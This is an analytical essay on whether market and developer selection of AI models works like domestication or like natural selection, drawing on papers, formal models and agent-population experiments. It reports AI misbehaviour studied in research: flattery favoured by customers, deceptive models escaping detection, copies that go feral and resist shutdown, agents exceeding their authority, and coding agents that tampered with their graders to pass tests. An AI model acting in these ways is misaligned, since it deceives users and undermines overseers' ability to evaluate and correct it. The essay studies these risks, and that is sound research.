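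A process's position in Darwinian space describes how closely it resembles biological evolution, but not which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements across lineages, because the lines of descent mix. But sharing can spread a harmful trait faster than inheritance could. Hendrycks gives the example of companies that saw TikTok's success and pushed addictive short videos onto their own users, acquiring the trait without descending from TikTok.

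### Whether control of reproduction decides the traits

Boudry and Friederich also define domestication by control of reproduction. They point out that people decided which models to build and release, whereas GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and make slightly different copies of itself until GPT-5 emerged. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out models that show signs of deceit or dominance-seeking, which would put such models at a reproductive disadvantage. They add that an army could instead select for lethality.

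But as with the broiler companies, control of reproduction doesn't determine the selector's criteria. Suppose a developer has to choose between two checkpoints, a blunt one that would keep 90% of its subscribers each month and a flattering one that would keep 92%. After a year, the blunt model would have 28% of its original subscribers and the flattering one 37%. Choosing the blunt model would therefore lose the developer almost a quarter of the customers it could have kept. A rich company might accept that loss, but one about to run out of money might not. Both companies control reproduction completely, so we can't predict from control alone whether flattery will spread.

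Boudry and Friederich answer that competition often rewards safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about it, and flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. They credit the safety of both industries to some combination of consumer preferences, regulation and liability law.

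Nuclear power is weak evidence that markets select for safety. Regulators set its safety standards, which some analysts cited by Boudry and Friederich consider excessive, so the example mainly shows that governments can override competition. Aviation is a better example, but customers can select against a harm only if they notice it, care about it and can tell which product caused it. Plane crashes usually meet these conditions because they are public, investigators can usually establish the cause, and many of the victims are customers. A person who makes a bad decision because a chatbot flattered them may never find out, and may have rated the answer highly. An AI agent can also harm people who never chose to use it.

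Boudry and Friederich identify two other differences. The first is that reactor regulators can concentrate on known failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas a general AI can go wrong in too many ways to list in advance. Their reply is that wide use also brings wide testing, with many kinds of people selecting for many things. The second is that engineers understand reactors and aeroplanes far better than neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked in similar ignorance for most of history, but concede that this sometimes went badly, as when some potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again.

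They conclude that opacity wouldn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. That seems right, but a selector with good intentions and full control of reproduction can still be unable to see an important trait. For example, a potato bred for food can turn out to be poisonous, even though it is a domesticated plant.

### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, the virus-evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry joined the dispute with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). *Evolvable AI* discusses systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises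 in an open environment without such control.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with blind selection. One example it discusses is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either. People did, however, confine the whole simulation to a sandbox.

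The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Successful agents produce more offspring. Müller and colleagues see such techniques as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry replies that people chose the tests and therefore the selection pressure. He is right about the system as its designers built it, but a fixed test leaves out every trait that doesn't affect the score, just as American dairy breeders long ignored fertility.

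Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with livestock. They argue that people selected animals for superficial traits, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, that did not affect how easy they were to control. They say developers will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for cognitive capacity for decades, and that the programs now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

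The contrast with livestock is overstated. Belyaev selected his foxes for tolerance of people, a trait close to controllability. Horses are an even better counterexample. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) notes that people selected horses for trainability as well as strength. Trainability is partly a mental ability, and it made horses easier to control.

Boudry's chess example has the opposite weakness. A chess program cannot act outside the game, so its skill could not help it escape even if it had some tendency to try. The example is fair evidence that ability doesn't automatically produce a desire for power, but it shows little about whether general ability would help a system evade control. It very likely would, just as greater intelligence helps an animal get out of an enclosure.

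Selecting AI models for intelligence could also change how inclined they are to evade control if the two traits are correlated, as milk yield and fertility are in dairy cows. Neither side estimates this correlation. If it is positive, selecting for intelligence would also select for evasion unless developers could measure evasion and selected against it at the same time.

Selecting AI agents for usefulness could reduce people's control over them, even if the agents don't seek power and no one selects for disobedience. For example, if an agent that seldom asks permission finishes more work than one that checks every step, customers may prefer it, and developers may then build its successors to ask even less often.

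### Many choosers

According to Müller and colleagues, Boudry and Friederich assume that someone has central control. Where weights are open, models are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. Müller and colleagues say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection can also change direction after release. A developer might select for docility, a platform for engagement, and attackers for the ability to cause damage.

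Boudry replies that having many breeders is not unusual. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dog breeds, often without planning to. He also argues that varied selectors make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type, just as different breeders produced different kinds of dogs. If a company selects an AI to be addictive, he blames the company's pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes, and sees no need to invoke blind evolution.

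The people in a market have intentions, but only about their own purchases. A customer who wants a report written by noon isn't trying to influence the next generation of models. Customers as a group have no more of a plan for AI than Buckley and Burgess had for their sheep, so their selection is unconscious.

Because there is no common plan, a customer who dislikes what AI models are becoming, unlike a breeder, can change only their own purchases. Developers and governments can change much more, though doing so has drawbacks. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can produce results that none of the participants intended. They would still call this process domestication and Hendrycks would call it natural selection, but the label does not affect which models customers buy.

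Boudry's point about variety holds for traits on which tastes differ. Dog owners wanted different sizes and coats, and got them. But hardly any wanted a dog that bit its owner, so nearly all selected against biting. AI users may want different tones of voice and lengths of answer, but if most of them enjoy hearing that they are right, their choices will favour flattery, even though millions of people are choosing independently.

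### What selectors cannot see

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, arguing that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control because evaluation of increasingly complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". Testers will judge a system by its behaviour, which makes it hard to rule out rare but catastrophic failures.

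Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says it was also true of almost all domestication. People selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics or embryology. Breeders have only recently been able to choose or alter genes directly.

The precedent is accurate, but it is less reassuring for AI, because one version can run in thousands of identical copies. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million requests. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to fall to 5%, *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *p*, or three million tests, assuming the tests resemble real use. A service that handled a billion requests a day would produce about a thousand such failures daily. However, unlike a dog breeder, who cannot recall puppies, a developer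 can quickly replace every copy on its own servers.

Testing is harder still if the model can recognise a test. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI that understood the selection criteria might hide its motives. But they point out that such an AI would already be selfish, so this doesn't explain how selection made it selfish. They argue that deception could have a Darwinian origin only if it increased over many generations without developers successfully selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

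Deceptive behaviour can also come from training on human writing, in which people lie and scheme. Boudry and Drexler both explain it this way. Boudry thinks the model only appears to deceive, because it has no interests of its own. Whether or not he is right, selection can act on any heritable difference in behaviour that affects which versions developers keep, whatever first produced it.

Boudry makes two conflicting claims about how deception affects a model's prospects. In the essay on brooms, he says that laboratories respond to deception by retraining models and selecting against it in later releases, so it seems to reduce fitness. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend at all on how successfully it deceives anyone. But if laboratories reject the deceptive models they catch, a deceptive model that avoids detection has better prospects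 than one that is caught. It still has no advantage over an equally capable honest model unless deception also improves its scores, perhaps by making poor work look good.

The two sides also disagree about what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulation now because some experts consider the collapse of human society possible. Boudry objects that the principle neglects the benefits people give up, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice as examples. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

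### Selection for pleasing people

Drexler says AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. Researchers select parameters, designs, data and training methods by how well the resulting system performs its tasks. An animal has to survive to reproduce, so its other abilities evolved to serve survival. An AI model's training objective normally contains no reward for the model's continued existence.

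Drexler points out that breeding is a limited analogy for training, because a failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, whereas each unsuccessful state in gradient descent helps determine the next adjustment. Still, trainers and breeders both reward results without specifying the internal changes, and both may get other traits along with the one they wanted.

Drexler's argument about self-preservation applies more to training than to what happens afterwards. Developers decide whether to keep or retire a released version as a whole, and a version that customers can't easily give up may last longer. Drexler allows for something like this in a footnote, which lists economic pressure on AI and corporate entities among the ways self-preserving behaviour could arise.

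In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Organisms compete for the resources they need to maintain themselves, so many evolved a drive for dominance. An AI system does not maintain itself and is selected for how well it satisfies its users' demands. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. He sees the danger in chatbots confirming people's delusions or unhealthy emotions, and cites cases of psychosis and suicide.

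Drexler also worries about systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want. He compares them to social media algorithms, which caused addiction and polarisation by succeeding at the task their designers set. Hendrycks lists the AI "yes man" among the traits that competition could favour, and Boudry describes current models as sycophantic to the point of annoyance. So all four expect selection to favour models that please people, but they disagree about whether it will also favour models that seek power.

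A submissive model can still endanger everyone except its user, for example if the user is a criminal. Heylighen's argument also works better for chatbots than for agents. Chatbot users read the answers and can stop using a model that becomes domineering, but people who give an agent a day's work may look only at the finished result. They would then be selecting for success at the task, with little idea of whether the agent lied to a supplier or exceeded its authority. Hendrycks's argument about weak constraints is much more plausible in that case.

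### When people lose control of copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection would probably favour AI systems that resisted shutdown if systems went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power over many generations. Müller and colleagues point out that models have already copied themselves in experiments. They do not attribute this ability to evolution, but say it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin.

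Copying alone would not meet Lewontin's conditions. The copies would need computers to run on, and the owners of those computers would have reason to remove the copies. Müller and colleagues warn that incomplete removal would favour the copies best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually through an accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs helping the defenders.

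Selection might not be blind even if AI systems escaped human control. Boudry and Friederich suggest that sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors. They would then select with foresight, and the traits that spread would depend on the systems' goals.

Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that the three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control, which "needs to be absolute and complete". That would be much stricter than domestication. When thousands of people download and modify an open model, people still control its reproduction, but without a central authority.

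Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think regulators need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would look for five properties:

- The system can replicate or start new instances.
- Prompts, memories, code or other components persist and are heritable.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
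- Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales or survival favour some variants.
- The system has access to an outside environment, for example through a browser or cloud service.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to record each agent's lineage, including merges and changes to its memories, tools and prompts. They could release an agent only if it met certain limits. For example, it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its variants would have to be signed and revocable.

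An ordinary commercial agent might have all five properties. A company's software could start new copies when demand rises, the agent could keep memories and use a browser, and the company could regularly fine-tune it and keep the version that sold best. The five properties therefore identify systems that can evolve, including domesticated ones. The limits on release are a better test of whether people are losing control, although revocation would be hard to enforce on open weights already downloaded. Even an agent that met every limit could become more flattering with each version if customers kept choosing the ones that flattered them.

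## Mathematical models in which people allocate the resources

Hendrycks and his critics argued mostly by analogy with dogs, airlines and chess programs. In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen called for a formal model in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models and that Hendrycks had leapt to extreme conclusions without one. Cowen wanted any model to assume that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that people can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff. He doubted that most people would choose ruthless assistants, since he wouldn't hire a ruthless employee himself.

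By late 2026, researchers had published several models in which people decide who gets the resources. All of them include some version of Cowen's first assumption, but they apply the second more loosely.

### The Price equation

George Price worked out a general equation for evolutionary change around 1970. Gardner (2020) goes through the short derivation step by step in *Price's equation made clear*.

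Give each AI model a share of the population, *q*, and a score on some trait, *z*, such as how often it flatters its users. Its relative fitness, *w*, is its new share divided by its old share. If its successor scores differently, call the difference Δ*z*. The old average of the trait is the sum of *qz* over all the models. The new average is the sum of *qw*(*z* + Δ*z*). Subtracting one from the other gives:

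change in average = (sum of *qwz* − sum of *qz*) + sum of *qw*Δ*z*

Relative fitness always averages exactly 1, because the new shares have to add up to 100%. The bracket is therefore the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages, which is the definition of a covariance. So:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × Δ*z*)

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if the models that gain share tend to have more of the trait. The other term, transmission, covers every difference between models and their successors.

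This example uses the three models from the share equation, with invented flattery scores. Suppose C's developer retrains C during the month to flatter less, and A and B stay the same.

| Model | Old share | Relative fitness | New share | Old flattery score | New flattery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 20% | 1.625 | 32.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

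The average flattery score starts at 0.36. Without the retraining, customers' move towards C, the flattering model, would have raised it to 0.4225, so the selection term is +0.0625. The developer's retraining of C gives a transmission term of 0.325 × (−0.2) = −0.065. The two terms nearly cancel, leaving the average at 0.3575.

*Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* notes that the covariance is the breeder's selection differential. In animal breeding, transmission usually offsets part of this differential. In the flock whose chosen parents averaged 10 units above the rest and whose lambs averaged 3 above, the selection term was 10 and the transmission term was −7. With AI models, the transmission term includes deliberate retraining, so it can be large and either positive or negative.

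Fitness in the Price equation can include survival as well as reproduction. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness as one plus births minus deaths. By this definition, a running copy of a model that stays in service has a fitness of 1 even if nobody copies it.

Choosing a different model as a successor's parent changes both terms but not their sum. A successor that engineers train from scratch, or merge from two older models, has no obvious single parent.

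The equation is an identity, so it can't predict anything without an account of what determines fitness and what determines the successors. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is just what a child learning football needs to know, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection. A covariance also does not identify a cause. C may be growing because it is cheap, in which case its flattery isn't contributing to the growth.

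### A tree of self-designed programs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by Kenneth Harris of University College London (April 2026), models programs that design their own successors. A program's fitness is the computing power that people give to its descendants. People can withhold computing power from a line of programs, but they don't influence the design of new ones, because each program produces its possible successors with fixed probabilities. Today's developers also influence design, since their engineers still choose data and training methods. Harris's assumption would fit a future in which AI systems do nearly all the design work.

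Biologists often treat mutation as small, random and roughly reversible. Harris replaces mutation with a tree of designs that starts from one program and never returns to an earlier one. The number of different programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a repeat is practically impossible.

A program's long-run success depends on its descendants as well as itself. Harris measures it by the lineage exponent, the average growth factor per generation of everything that descends from the program, over an unlimited number of generations. The average is geometric because growth compounds. Suppose program P has a fitness of 1.5 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.0, while program R has a fitness of 0.8 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. P's line is larger for the first four generations. R's line overtakes it in the fifth, since 0.8 × 1.2⁴ is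 about 1.66, and is 17 times as large after twenty generations. P's lineage exponent is 1.0 and R's is 1.2, although P itself has the higher fitness.

A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. As the tree branches, some programs lose part of the first program's potential. Their lines may flourish for a while, but their share eventually shrinks towards zero.

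If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than the program that designed it, average fitness can fall to zero. People can't prevent this by reallocating computing power, because there is only one design to give it to. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is negative.

Harris shows that a condition he calls "η-locking" rules this out. Each program must have at least some minimum probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which only ever produces more copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest level that any lineage can reach. The locked copies of a very fit program keep growing at the same high rate, however badly its other descendants turn out, and eventually crowd out everything that grows more slowly. A weaker condition, that some fraction of successors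 be at least as fit as their parent, only guarantees a minimum rate of long-run growth, so average fitness can keep rising and falling.

The fixed weights of a model version resemble a locked copy. A developer that keeps the old version can go back to it if its successor turns out worse. But Harris's locked copies keep their fitness forever, while a real version loses customers as its rivals improve, and its developer may retire it. Convergence to maximum fitness wouldn't guarantee safety. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the rare exceptions could do more harm than the rest did good, even if nearly all programs were close to maximum fitness.

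Harris then models a program's fitness as the sum of the computing power it earns by being useful and the computing power it earns by deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two traits evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing useful successors. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both usefulness and deception rise to their maximum. If usefulness gives two programs a fitness of 1.2 each and deception adds 0.1 to one of them, the deceptive program's copies outnumber the honest one's by about five to one after twenty generations.

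This result is unsurprising, given the assumption that people reward both traits. The most questionable assumption is that the two traits are independent. If deception used computing power needed for useful work, or if evaluators caught deceivers often enough, the fittest program might deceive very little.

Harris's tentative remedy is to allocate computing power by performance on a well-defined computational task rather than by human judgement. Flattery would have no effect on a proof checker, for example. He concedes that programs could still exploit flaws in the task, which researchers call reward hacking, but he expects selection for deceiving human evaluators to weaken.

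### When the test is a proxy too

Programs can fool objective tests too, and such tests only stand in for what people want. Lo and Zhao's paper on adaptation describes a coding agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for invented tool use by removing the markers the test relied on to detect it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a larger case, an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 with roughly 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

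The adaptation paper also works out what a flawed test does in theory. Lo and Zhao suppose that conditions change, so that a different behaviour becomes best, and that only one individual in 10,000 already has it. They compare how long a population takes to eliminate 99% of the resulting loss in growth:

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Fixed behaviours (Darwinian) | 145 |
| Inherited learning that closes a tenth of the gap each generation (Lamarckian) | 22 |
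| An agent also tries one variant of itself each generation (agent-directed) | 6.2 |
| An agent tries ten variants and keeps the best | 3.9 |

In these runs, every variant closes a random fraction of the remaining gap, up to half, and the evaluator always recognises the best variant. Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a slightly wrong target. The agent improves just as quickly by the evaluator's measure but settles on the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants only makes it reach that behaviour sooner.

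The population can still recover because reproduction still depends on real success, so any lineage that kept the right behaviour gradually outgrows the others. But recovery can be extremely slow. In the example above, the best behaviour is to choose one of two actions 60% of the time. If the evaluator's target were 55%, the correct lineage would grow only about 0.5% faster per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population. If every developer had trained towards the same flawed benchmark, no correct lineage would remain.

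*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models that reproduce according to their scores on an imperfect test. Each model holds several "beliefs". A belief has a true value, which can be negative, and a signal, which determines its effect on the score. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value. At the start, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive if value and signal are uncorrelated, and about a tenth are deceptive even at a correlation of 0.8.

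In the simplest version, Eicher ran 50 simulations at each level of correlation. As the correlation rose from 0 to 1, the final proportion of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% to zero. But the average test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have distinguished an excellent test from a worthless one. Harsher selection mainly made the populations settle sooner and had little effect on the outcome.

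Eicher also drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Some of that 32% was probably there from the start, because a belief from the neutral cluster also counts as deceptive if its value happens to be slightly negative and it raises the score.

Several remedies did poorly alone. Steadily improving the evaluator's ability to detect true value reduced deception a little but lowered the scores. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. When Eicher combined both changes with mutation, deception fell by about 9 percentage points and true value rose, while scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not try the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear that all of them were necessary. The simulation also improved the evaluator automatically, whereas a real developer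 would have to find out how to improve it.

Eicher calls better evaluation on its own "an economically destructive choice" because it lowers scores. That seems too strong. A developer doesn't lose sales just by marking its own models more strictly, but it does if customers keep judging by the old test and a rival keeps training for it.

So Harris's remedy works best where the test covers nearly everything people want, as with a computer-checked proof. Much of what customers buy, such as advice or a readable report, has no test of that kind. A developer could still use objective criteria to choose which versions to release, but it can't make customers use the same criteria.

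### How accurately people must aim their favours

Cowen expected AIs to evolve to please people because people would reproduce the ones that did. In their coevolution paper, Lo and Zhao point out that helpful behaviour spreads only if people favour the particular systems that helped them. Otherwise, an AI lineage might make people healthier or richer, and so better able to support AI, but its rivals would receive that support too without having helped.

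The individuals in the model are equal units of computing power, each enough to run one copy of a reference model. In every cycle of training and deployment, a copy either puts all its resources into multiplying or gives up a fraction *c* to serve people. With probability *p*, a cycle includes a failure that affects every copy at once, such as a fault in shared weights. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. An *s* of 0.5 means that they don't distinguish between the two, and 1 means that they never make a mistake. Because growth compounds, a lineage that loses nearly everything in a failure falls far behind. Being helpful some of the time can therefore benefit a lineage by protecting it against such losses, even though it slows growth in normal cycles.

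If people only help after failures, selection favours some helpful behaviour only when their accuracy exceeds a minimum:

minimum *s* = [(1 − *p*) × *c* × (1 + *k*) + *p*] ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *c* + 2*p*]

Here *k* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it. Suppose that a failure occurs once in 50 cycles and that helping costs 10% of a copy's resources. The minimum is then about 86% for a lineage that can't restore itself at all, and about 93% if *k* is 0.1. Once *k* reaches about 0.2, even perfect accuracy is not enough. Lo and Zhao's formula for the proportion of helpful actions that selection favours gives these results:

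| Accuracy of people's favours | Lineage cannot restore itself | *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% |

These numbers are discouraging, but they apply when people do nothing for AI systems except repair them. Lo and Zhao also allow for customers who pay in normal times. If the reward is a fraction *B* of what a copy normally earns, selection favours helping all the time whenever (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*. With a cost of 10%, the reward must be at least 12.5% if accuracy is 90%, and at least 50% if accuracy is 60%. Of all the models, this version is probably the closest to Cowen's contracts, and it is much more relevant to a product with monthly subscribers than the repair-only version.

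People also have to be willing to check. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who check do the extra work for no extra benefit. In the model, their numbers grow more slowly than everyone else's, and checking disappears. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, over generations of 25 to 30 years, which is far too slow to describe how customers' behavior changes. But people can free-ride even if checking isn't inherited. Someone who tests a chatbot's honesty before subscribing helps all its other users and gets little in return.

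Punishing bad behaviour has a different problem, which is that the penalty can be too large as well as too small. Lo and Zhao give an example in which complying reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking compliance reduces it by 15%, escaping from control reduces it by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one case in ten. Genuine compliance does best only if the penalty takes away between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Selfish systems do best if the penalty is smaller, and fakers do best if it is larger, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake. At a penalty of 90%, compliant systems keep 82% of their potential growth and fakers keep 85%. The upper limit exists because fakers in this model are never caught, so better detection would raise it.

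Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions because the parameters are hard to estimate. They acknowledge that they left out the organisations that develop and deploy AI, and Harris and Eicher also left them out. In all these models, "people" or "the evaluator" allocate resources as if they did not have to compete for customers.

### Selection within developers and among them

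Economists have long treated competition among companies as selection. Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that companies need not understand why they succeed. In a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), he writes that companies that make a profit survive and those that suffer losses disappear. A company doesn't have to earn the *maximum* profit to survive, so a developer can give up some income for the sake of safety and last as long as it covers its costs.

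In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter describe companies as running largely on routines, which persist from year to year much as inherited traits do. Profitable companies expand and spread their routines. Struggling companies look for new ones, often by imitating a successful rival. A developer's habits in training and testing models could be routines of this kind.

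The Price equation can separate the two levels. Treat each developer as the individual, and let its trait be the average over its models, weighted by use:

change in market average = Cov(developer's relative growth, developer's average trait) + average of (relative growth × change inside the developer)

The covariance term measures selection among developers. The rest of the change occurs within developers, as they release, retire and retrain models. Each developer's internal change has its own Price equation, with a selection term for the developer's choice among versions and a transmission term for retraining. Gardner describes how biologists similarly divide selection into between-group and within-group parts. In Muir's experiment, the groups were cages of hens.

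In an invented example, two developers, A and B, start with equal shares of the market. The trait is how often their models correct a user who is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. A's models average 0.6 and B's average 0.4. In each period, use of A's models stays constant (a growth factor of 1.0) and use of B's rises by a fifth (1.2).

Average growth in the first period is 1.1, so A's share falls from 50% to 45.5%. If neither developer changes its models, the market average falls from 0.5 to 0.491, so the market term is −0.009. If A instead raises its own average by 0.05, the within-developer term is 0.455 × 0.05 = +0.023, and the market average rises to 0.514. A has then *overridden* competition, in the sense that the market average moved in the direction A chose although demand alone would have lowered it.

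Keeping this up is harder. The table continues the calculation at the same growth rates. If A raises its trait every period, the trait reaches its ceiling of 1 in the eighth.

| Period | A's share | Market average if A changes nothing | If A raises its trait once | If A raises it every period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.491 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.482 | 0.502 | 0.523 |
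| 4 | 0.33 | 0.465 | 0.481 | 0.530 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.438 | 0.447 | 0.513 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.428 | 0.435 | 0.483 |

A single improvement puts the average ahead for two periods, and by the third it is below 0.5 again. Even if A improves its models every period, the average peaks in the fourth and then declines. To hold the market average steady, A has to raise its trait in each period by:

gap between A and B × (average growth ÷ A's growth − 1)

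In the first period, the requirement is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. It increases as B's growing share pulls average growth towards 1.2, and every success by A widens the gap and increases the requirement further.

The within-developer term can reflect competition as well as free choice. If A's managers notice its falling share and copy B's routines, as Nelson and Winter would expect, A's trait goes down. This fall appears as a change within A, even though competition caused it. The calculation also doesn't show why B grows faster. If B grows faster only because its models are cheaper, A might recover by cutting its price, without making its models less willing to disagree.

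A can cut its price only if it has a profit margin to give up. If it does, and the lower price raises its growth factor from 1.0 to 1.1, A would have 30% of the market after ten periods instead of 14%. By Alchian's criterion, A could also accept the shrinking share, because its use is constant and it can continue indefinitely if it covers its costs. Covering them becomes difficult if the cost of training a competitive successor keeps rising while A's revenue does not.

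Customers who value the trait would help more. If enough of them preferred models that correct mistakes, A's growth could match or exceed B's, and the market term would be zero or positive. A would then no longer be overriding its customers' choices, because both would favor the trait. Estimates of demand would be needed to determine whether real customers value it.

Common rules reduce the variation between developers. If a regulator required every model to score at least 0.6, B would have to match A's starting score, and customers could no longer move to a less candid model. As long as both developers stayed at 0.6, the market term would be zero, even if one grew faster than the other. Any disadvantage of the trait would affect them both. But their scores would differ again if A exceeded the minimum, and a developer outside the regulator's reach could still offer customers a model that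 scores 0.4.

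## Experiments that put populations of AI agents under selection

In the models above, researchers specified each trait and how it affected growth. Real language models already have traits, some of which are linked in ways nobody has documented. Several groups have therefore had populations of agents, programs in which a language model does tasks on someone's behalf, compete with each other. These experiments are small and artificial, but they can show which other behaviours change when people select for only one.

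### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up twenty agents to answer arithmetic questions, typically to find the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. All ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each question. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and writing text was free. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost one unit.

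An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the result to a new agent. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model was given the payment rule. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't learn what earned money. Each run lasted 25 rounds, and each market had ten runs.

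At the start, the average agent lost about the same amount in both markets. In the accuracy market, it got 37% of answers correct and lost 215 units a round (100 minus 63% of 500). In the token market, it wrote 309 tokens a round and lost 209 units. At either rate, an agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

| Average of ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
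| Correct answers, round 1 → round 25 | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 → round 25 | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Charging for tokens cut token use by almost half and reduced accuracy to 10%, although accuracy was not priced. No run of the token market ended with higher token use or higher accuracy than any run of the accuracy market.

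Accuracy fell because this model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out its working. Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. They correlated nearly as strongly (0.78) in the neutral condition, where selection favored neither trait, so selection did not create the correlation. The loss of accuracy was a correlated response, like the loss of fertility in dairy cows.

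The evolved prompts are in plain English, so anyone can see what changed. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Even then, the average agent in the token market wrote 160 tokens and lost 60 units a round, so selection for brevity had probably not finished.

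### Why the experiment needed a neutral condition

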